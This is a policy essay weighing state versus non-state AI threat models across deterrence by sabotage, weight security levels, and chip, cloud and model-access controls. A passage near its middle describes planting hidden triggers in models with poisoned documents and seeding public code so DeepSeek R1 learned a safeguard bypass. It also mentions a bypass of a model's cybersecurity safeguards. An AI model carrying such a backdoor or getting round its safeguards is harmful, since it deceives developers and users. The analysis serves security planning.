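Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Governments could clarify vague lines through talks, or use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

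The reply about timing matters more, because if MIRI's worst case is right and a recursion takes only days or weeks, there is no time for a gradual series of warnings. The comparison with the power grid is weak because a country notices at once when its lights go out, whereas AI research may become fully automated without any such obvious event. A vague line is much harder to enforce when the other side can plausibly deny having crossed it.

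### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Saboteurs must also be able to do enough damage. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither.

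In an earlier critique that Mazarr summarises, he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Iran has bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but neither of those states is a nuclear power, and a few successful strikes don't show that anyone could disable a whole industry.

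Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects easy targets. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Most developers have lax security, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

Even so, a successful attack may only delay the project. If a state can restart after each failure, a *q* of 0.81 per attempt gives it about a 65 per cent chance of success within five attempts (1 − 0.81⁵). Saboteurs would therefore have to succeed repeatedly or do damage that takes years to repair.

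Rehman and his colleagues' more basic objection is that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so *L* may be little more than the money spent before the attack. To raise *L*, the rival would also have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on non-AI assets. MIRI considers punishment more dangerous than making a project fail, because punishment makes uncontrolled escalation more likely.

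Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent a determined state from racing. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, and threats aimed specifically at recursion would give it a reason to choose less risky methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know how determined it was. This is a reasonable argument that threats can slow a race, which is a weaker claim than that they can prevent one. However, Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would press on at all costs against such opposition.

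The critics' greatest fear is escalation. The RAND critique warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja think the pressure to escalate would exist anyway, unless states cooperate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Hendrycks and Khoja regard an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence.

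But a nuclear-armed country whose data centres have been hit will decide for itself whether the attack was self-defence. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the country may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. Advance warnings and remote data centres would reduce this danger somewhat, but they can't remove it while the threat includes missile strikes on another nuclear power.

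### Earlier limits or better protection

The critics propose different alternatives. MIRI, for example, would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power needed for frontier AI. Rivals could see and disrupt these more easily than a change in how a laboratory does research. However, drawing the line earlier would delay some of AI's benefits along with its dangers.

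Mazarr would replace threats of attack with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would coordinate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Each would also keep investing in AI so that neither fell decisively behind. Above all, they would make their societies and AI industries harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

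Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, which is almost the opposite of what MAIM's proponents recommend. In the model above, these measures lower *q* and make racing more attractive. They do little harm if Mazarr is right that no country can gain sudden dominance, and they spare everyone the fear of a first strike. But if he is wrong, they remove one of the few ways to stop a country about to gain that dominance.

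### Why the threat does not reach small groups

Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM only for states, since they do not think anyone can reliably deter terrorists.

Sabotage requires a target, such as the enormous data centres that a frontier project depends on. A terrorist group, however, may be running a downloaded model on a rented server in a city that nobody has identified. If the police shut that server down, the group can download the model again elsewhere. For such a group, *q* is close to zero.

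A threat of punishment is little more effective, because a group that has no territory and whose members are willing to die has little to lose. With a gain of 100 and a loss of only 5, *q* would have to exceed 95 per cent. The threat also has to reach someone who can call off the attack, and the group needs a way to show it has done so, neither of which is possible if the group is unknown.

Deterrence is also more likely to fail when there are more actors to deter. If two states each have a 99 per cent chance of being deterred, the chance that both hold back is about 98 per cent. For 200 groups, even with the same unrealistically high chance for each, it is about 13 per cent.

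Some non-state actors are easier to threaten than others. The Islamic State once governed territory, and criminals who want to enjoy their money have reason to fear arrest. Rivals can also hold a government responsible for a group it pays or shelters. Deterrence depends on whether an actor has a known location and something to lose, which is true of nearly every state but few terrorist cells.

A government can still be hard to deter if it doesn't know how close its own companies are to a recursion, in which AI systems design their successors. A threat can't directly prevent an accident, but it may discourage a decision that makes one likely, such as letting a recursion run with little supervision. The same reasoning applies to a secret biological weapons program, but a laboratory is much easier to hide than a frontier data centre.

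## How much security does each threat model demand of AI developers?

A government that is afraid to race openly for a frontier model may try to steal one. Theft would let it skip the long training run that its rivals could watch and sabotage. Each developer therefore has to decide how capable a thief to prepare for.

Developers use two kinds of protection. Safeguards on use, such as refusals, monitoring and customer identity checks, are meant to stop anyone with an account from misusing the model, while security for the weights is meant to prevent their theft. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic tested separately whether the safeguards on use could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers", and a company can pass one of these tests while failing the other.

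Whether an actor is a state or not doesn't reliably predict whether it will steal a model or use it as a customer. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through ordinary access routes. The companies allegedly shared bulk-bought premium subscriptions among their developers and hid their location by using grey-market resellers. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it gave the orders.

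According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies want providers to verify customers' identities and look for accounts that run around the clock. Providers could also send suspects to weaker models without telling them. An honest customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing why.

### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

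*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues (RAND, 2024), provides the usual scale for protecting weights. They interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights, from attacking outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five tiers of attacker and, for each, a security level (SL) that would probably stop most operations of that kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the attacker definitions, which give rough upper limits for a single operation.

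| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Regular software updates, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
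| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but already have access) | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
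| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Defending against only non-state actors mostly requires no more than SL3, while defending against leading states requires at least SL4. The exceptions are non-state groups backed by a government, which may have the resources of a higher tier.

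Even SL4 is meant to stop only most standard state operations, not all of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of these a year. If a developer had a 95 per cent chance of repelling each of ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A model's large file size helps the defender, because a thief with limited bandwidth needs a long time to copy it. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, 23 days at a megabyte a second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second, by which time the model would be worthless. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to move from SL3 towards SL4 by stretching a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. But a commercial service also has to send answers to its customers.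 RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

### What the higher levels cost

RAND describes costs that rise steeply with each level, though it gives no prices. A developer can reach SL1 largely by buying standard products and configuring them properly, and SL2 by applying the industry's best practices everywhere. SL3's requirements include a well-funded, elite outside team that tries to break in. SL4 also reduces productivity, because researchers can no longer work freely with the weights. Some experts thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

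The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed about whether the measures for the highest levels would work at all. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that adopts the state threat model therefore has to spend the most on the measures whose effectiveness experts are least sure of.

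In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected developers to need help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out a first version of requirements for data centres, drawing on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for equipment that might leak signals. Some SL5 measures could take years to put in place, so a developer may have to start building before it knows whether it will have a model that needs them.

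Outsiders know little about which security levels developers have reached. Lisa Thiergart guessed in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that the companies had not said so publicly. If she was right, most developers were not ready for even a standard operation by a leading state.

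Companies' security labels can be misleading. Anthropic calls its 2025 protections ASL-3, which sounds like RAND's SL3, but RAND's level covers insiders. Anthropic at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats ASL-3 covers. In May 2025 it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

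### Whom the developers name

James Zhang's 2026 thesis, which also contains the taxonomy of attackers, collects every description of a malicious actor from twelve developers' safety policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of these descriptions concern people a model might help, and few concern people who might steal it.

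Novices appear most often in AI developers' threat models. Amazon worries about "a non-subject matter expert", and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, about someone with only introductory biology experience. Anthropic, Magic and OpenAI also include people with little expertise, and OpenAI mentions terrorists. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft describe well-resourced actors as well as less capable ones. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any threat actors, and xAI apparently doesn't either.

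| Company and policy | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 (April 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds; moderately resourced teams with expert support; well-resourced and well-staffed actors | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
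| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2.0 (April 2025) | Novices, experts, non-state actors, terrorists | Unilateral actors, professional hackers |

In the policy passages that Zhang collects, only Google DeepMind names state actors as a threat. Anthropic comes close when it refers to the strongest plausible actors "not bound by a credible governance regime", which could describe a hostile government or a terrorist group. Anthropic mentioned state programs in its 2025 threshold for expert teams, but its 2026 wording refers only to teams. The new wording also covers a rich terrorist organisation, but makes it less clear which thieves the security has to stop.

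Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded state programs that target the company, but none of the 2026 passages excludes state attackers outright. If a company leaves states out of a list of likely misusers, we still can't tell whether it defends its weights against them. A written promise wouldn't be enough to settle this either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The paper found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to check whether it had kept its word.

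Zhang finds the companies' descriptions of attackers too uneven to compare. Magic is unusually precise, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power to break critical infrastructure. Other companies write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, so two companies can test for the same danger with different attackers in mind. DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, even though they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

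Zhang's taxonomy would make companies rate an attacker separately on each of six attributes. Money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time tiers from less than a day to more than six months. RAND puts all attackers on a single scale, where attackers in each tier have every ability of those in the tiers below. Zhang's method can describe a small cell of extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience. Such a cell might use a chatbot dangerously but be bad at theft, so a developer that uses only one scale could easily choose the wrong protection.

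### Google DeepMind's case for lower security

Google DeepMind uses this difference between users and thieves to decide how well to protect its weights. Zhang quotes its reasoning about exfiltration, or theft of the weights: the actors likely to gain most from CBRN help are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of RAND's third tier, which contains crime syndicates, insiders and well-resourced terrorists. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2 for this risk, as Stelling and colleagues record, and it adopts RAND's goals for that level but not its list of measures.

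The argument is that theft makes a weapon more likely only if someone can both steal the model and gain from having it. A novice may gain a lot from a model's advice but can't break into a developer's servers. A major power can break in, but it gains less because it already employs experts. If hardly anyone meets both conditions, stronger protection for the weights prevents few attacks, and the money is better spent on the filters that novices face.

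By the same reasoning, other abilities need much higher security. A model that could automate AI research would be of little use to a novice, who has no data centre to run thousands of copies. A major power could make full use of it and is also the most capable of stealing it. So a company can reasonably accept SL2 for a model that explains virology but require SL4 or higher for one that designs its own successors. If a single model can do both, it needs the higher level.

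For biological weapons, the argument is weaker than it looks. RAND's third tier includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, and Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars. A similar group today could afford a $1 million break-in and would have strong reason to want an unfiltered model. RAND also calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, which does not cover them. Some actors who gain less from models still gain enough to matter. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 suggest that models already help expert teams, some of which work for governments.

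How far developers should raise security depends on which of these objections one accepts. SL3 is the right level against rich terrorists and insiders. By RAND's definitions, it does not reliably stop a leading state, so a developer worried that a state weapons program will steal its model gains little from SL3 unless it goes on to SL4.

### If a state steals a model and then loses or shares it

Google DeepMind's argument also depends on a stolen model staying with the thief, but governments lose secrets too. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. One of its examples is a collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time leaked irreversibly.

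A terrorist group could get a model through a state that has stolen it. The chance of this is the chance that the state steals the model, multiplied by the chance that the state's copy then reaches the group before an equally capable open-weight model is available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first chance is 40 per cent for a developer at SL2 and the second is 5 per cent. The group then has a 2 per cent chance of getting the model this way. If it has a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing the model itself, it is four times as likely to get it through the state. Moving to SL4 might reduce the state's chance of theft to 10 per cent, and the group's chance of getting the model through the state to 0.5 per cent.

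In this example, security against spies is the best defence against terrorists, even though the terrorists themselves are bad at stealing models. This result depends on *s*, which nobody has measured. A government has good reasons to keep *s* low, because a stolen model loses value once others have it, and an attack using a leaked copy might be traced back to the government that lost it.

Time also limits *s*. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by several months, so a copy that leaks a year after the theft may give terrorists little they couldn't already download. If the leading developers stopped publishing weights, a stolen copy would stay useful for longer. If that raised *s* from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance in the SL2 example would rise from 2 to 8 per cent. Restricting open releases would therefore make protection against state thieves more important for preventing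 terrorism.

A government might also give the model to its own companies, which seems more plausible to me than a deliberate gift to terrorists. A company could use it to improve a product and then publish the product's weights. Terrorists would then benefit even though nobody leaked the model or meant to help them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has 100 engineers for security and safeguards on use. The numbers here are invented, but say SL2 takes 10 engineers, SL3 takes 30 and SL4 takes 80, while basic safeguards take 20 and strong ones take 70.

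| Division | Weights | Use | Who can still get dangerous help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built around non-state actors | 30 engineers, SL3 | 70 engineers, strong | Leading states that steal the model, and anyone to whom they pass it |
| Built around state programs | 80 engineers, SL4 | 20 engineers, basic | Patient novices and criminals with ordinary accounts; states that make the theft a top priority |
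| Google DeepMind's reasoning for CBRN weapons | 10 engineers, SL2 | 70 engineers, strong, with 20 to spare | Leading states, crime syndicates, rich terrorist groups and insiders who steal the model |

An even split would be wasteful here. Fifty engineers on the weights would complete SL3 and leave SL4 unfinished, and 50 on safeguards would not be enough for the strong version. Real security improves more gradually than in this example. Still, RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief needs only one way in. RAND generally advises developers to do one level well before they invest in the next.

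The two budgets overlap somewhat. RAND's SL3 includes monitoring for malicious queries and limits on how much one account can ask, since a customer can copy part of a model's ability from its answers. The account checks that the US agencies recommend against Chinese companies may also catch a criminal who uses stolen access keys. These measures are sensible to buy first for a company that can't decide between the two threat models.

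A developer can also divide its security budget by model. Before release, a model has no outside customers, so theft and misuse by staff are the main dangers, and most of the effort should go into protecting the weights. After release, filters and account checks matter much more. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, keeping the old weights secret does little to stop terrorists, and the developer can move engineers to securing its next model. A developer worried about states would have given that next model priority from the start.

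### What protecting the weights leaves out

A rival state may want the developer's methods more than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method is useful mainly to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although a weaker thief could sell it, so the theft of methods is largely a problem for the state threat model. Preventing it is burdensome. A method can leak in a conversation or through a glimpse of a screen, so the highest levels of protection may mean restricting researchers' travel and whom they talk to.

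Attackers can also do harm without stealing anything. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines tampering, in which an attacker secretly changes how a model behaves. For example, a government could tamper with an American coding model so that it inserts subtle flaws into software for US agencies. RAND's levels are about keeping the weights secret, and Banerjee and Aarne find no comparable framework for tampering.

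States are also the most capable attackers when it comes to tampering, but tampering can take few resources. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. They also describe a lone security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. He never had to enter DeepSeek's systems, so even SL5 protection of the weights would not have stopped him. DeepSeek would have had to check its training data to catch him, and none of the three budgets above covers that.

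## What would each position do with chips, cloud services and model access?

A developer can protect its own model weights, but it can't stop a rival from buying chips and training a similar model. Governments can restrict chip sales, check where the chips end up, make cloud companies vet their customers, require reports on large training runs, and limit who may use or publish a model. American rules matter most because American companies design most of the leading AI chips.

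### What eight chips can do, and what 600,000 can do

Toner's contrast between eight chips in a basement and a cluster of hundreds of thousands is a useful test for each of these tools. The length of a training run is roughly

*time* = operations needed / (number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Nvidia's H200, an older chip that can still train leading models, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table assumes that developers achieve 40 per cent of this. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of the number of operations used to train Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) and Grok 4 (a speculative 5 × 10²⁶).

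| Chips | Where the number comes from | A run the size of Kimi K2.5's | A run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Toner's basement | 57 years | About 5,000 years |
| 750 | What a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a US licence | 7 months | 53 years |
| 10,000 | H200s that several Chinese internet companies each obtained in 2026 | 17 days | 4 years |
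| 600,000 | H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | Under a day | 24 days |

The bottom row is a theoretical limit, because nobody could spread a training run perfectly across so many chips. The top row shows why a basement is an unlikely place for a training run, but eight chips are enough to run many downloaded models.

### Export controls and the H200

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy for the H200 and similar chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the agency would refuse a licence with case-by-case review.

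Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions on the shipments that include a cap at half of what Nvidia ships to American customers, independent testing in the United States and a 25 per cent tariff. The buyer also has to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

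Congress may tighten the rules again. Maggie Eastland reports for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

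These controls work best against a state that has money but no chip industry. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI chips from "rogue actors", a term that covers both terrorist groups and small pariah states. Terrorists need only a handful of chips, but a pariah state that wants to train its own leading model needs thousands and has no domestic supplier, so refusing to sell them can stop it.

China can also get chips through smugglers. In November 2025 US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 they charged three more people over shipments worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro was among those charged in March. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears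 US Senate* quotes a senator's office as saying there are at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, a $100 million deal would buy about 3,300 chips. Those chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in 50 days, but one the size of Grok 4's would take 12 years. Smuggling on this scale therefore undermines controls on mid-sized clusters much more than controls on the largest ones.

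These figures don't show what share of smuggled chips the authorities catch. The bill the Senate passed would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information brings in, which may reveal more smuggling.

China also makes its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. That is a third of the number of H200s held up in Hong Kong, though Huawei's output has probably risen since. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's chips in late 2025 as slower than Nvidia's but increasingly good enough for commercial use.

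The Match Act, also attached to the defence bill, would target this production by restricting sales of chipmaking machines, including the lithography tools that print circuits onto silicon. The version introduced in April gave allies 150 days to adopt similar limits before the United States acted alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Allied cooperation matters because the most important toolmakers are Dutch and Japanese. The Dutch company ASML still expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue.

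### Checking where the chips are

A licence controls only the first sale, and smugglers divert chips that have already been exported legally. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to track high-end chips reliably by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding geolocation to the chips.

The Chip Security Act, the third of the bills, would legally require this for chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections of the buyer's site, statements by the company, and signals from the chip.

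A trusted server can check how far away a chip is by sending it a message that only that chip can answer correctly and timing the reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this method to confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre had not moved to mainland China. A slow answer is weaker evidence, since busy networks also cause delays.

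The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, though he has nothing in writing. Around the start of December, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign customers who rent out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location to US auditors. That makes it hard to argue that the requirements are technically infeasible, at least for cooperative customers.

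The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. The version that a House committee passed 42 to 0 did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the Commerce Secretary waive some duties, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee text mentions "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones, so a smuggler would have time to remove evidence before the inspector arrives. Rehman, who claims no legal training, also objects to giving the government up to a year to introduce the requirement.

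Location tracking could expose a company that diverts thousands of chips, because the company would struggle to explain why so many did not report their locations. It would not stop China from using the chips it already has. It also would not flag a small group that runs a downloaded model on eight chips kept where the seller delivered them.

### Checking who rents computing power

AI developers can rent chips instead of buying them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel describes Malaysia adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. American lawyers had long treated renting chips to such companies as legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling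 computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H200 chips and counts 22 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

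The rule requires a supplier to find out whether the data centre's customers belong to, or answer to, companies from these countries. If the data centre won't say, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Linked sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence in most cases.

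A Chinese company could still hide behind a front company or rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, though the resulting small clusters would be hard to combine for one large run. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that existing law did not. The AI Overwatch Act would add provisions on remote access.

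This customer check is built around states. It is based on where a company has its headquarters and applies only to large amounts of computing power. A terrorist in France who rents eight chips would not trigger it. To catch him, a provider would have to check both who its customers were and what they were doing, even for the smallest ones.

Such checks produce many false alarms. Suppose a million customers a year rent at least eight chips and ten of them are dangerous. A check that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag nine dangerous customers and about 10,000 harmless ones. If only 300 customers rent 750 chips or more, the same error rate produces about three false alarms, which investigators can resolve by telephone. Customer checks aimed at states are therefore cheap and fairly intrusive for a few companies, while checks aimed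 at lone attackers become a form of mass surveillance. Providers can reduce the burden by checking closely only when a customer does something unusual, though a patient attacker will try to look ordinary.

### Reporting large training runs

A reporting threshold requires a developer to tell the government about any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the figure at 10²⁵ and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

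Officials can learn from a report which companies may soon have a dangerous capability, then ask for tests or warn hospitals and utilities. The report alone doesn't stop anyone. Reporting works on companies that obey the law, but a foreign military program would not file a report, and terrorists don't train models of this size.

A threshold also misses efficient developers. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 is well above both general thresholds and Kimi K2.5 is below both, although the two models score about the same.

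A law with a fixed computation threshold would not serve either position for long, because they would want to change it in opposite directions. Someone worried about terrorists wants to know about every model that reaches a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that better methods have halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that continues, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁴ after two years to catch the same ability, and would cover many more developers. Someone worried about a race between states wants to follow the frontier, so the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow, and would keep covering only a few companies.

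### Limits on using and releasing models

In June 2026 the US government applied export law to the models themselves. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the company was ordered to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The order's terms did not bar American citizens from using the models, but Anthropic shut off both for all its customers to be sure of complying.

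The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for future models. They also report doubts about whether export law allows such orders.

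Nationality is a poor way to sort customers if the worry is misuse. The order would have let an American extremist keep his account while cutting off a hospital in Canada. It would have made more sense as a measure against foreign governments, because their employees would lose easy access, though they could still use false identities or steal the weights. Critics quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) thought the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, which would count against it even if foreign governments are the main concern.

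Anthropic already had a more precise tool in tiered access. Fable 5, the public version, passes certain questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a limited group. With tiered access, a stranger can use the model for most things but has to prove who he is before he gets help with the dangerous ones. A determined attacker can still steal a trusted customer's access keys, as some criminals have done, or wait for an open-weight model.

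Limits on open release would block that last option for a while. A government could require a developer to test a model before publishing its weights, or to delay publication until defenders have prepared. Only developers under that government's authority would have to comply, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The United States has recently moved the other way, with the November rule abolishing a Biden-era export control on the weights of advanced models that officials had never enforced. Even that control exempted weights already published, so it was a measure against theft and foreign transfer, and terrorists could still have downloaded open models.

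### What each position would put first

| Tool | Policy built around non-state actors | Policy built around state programs |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Low priority, since small groups need few chips | First priority, to limit who can train frontier models |
| Chip location checks | Low priority | High priority, against smuggling and for later verification |
| Cloud customer checks | High priority, covering small customers and what they do | High priority, covering large customers and who owns them |
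| Reports on training runs | A threshold that falls, as early warning of misuse | A threshold that rises, to follow the race |
| Limits on use and release | First priority, with tiered access and delays to open release | Useful mainly for keeping new abilities from rivals |

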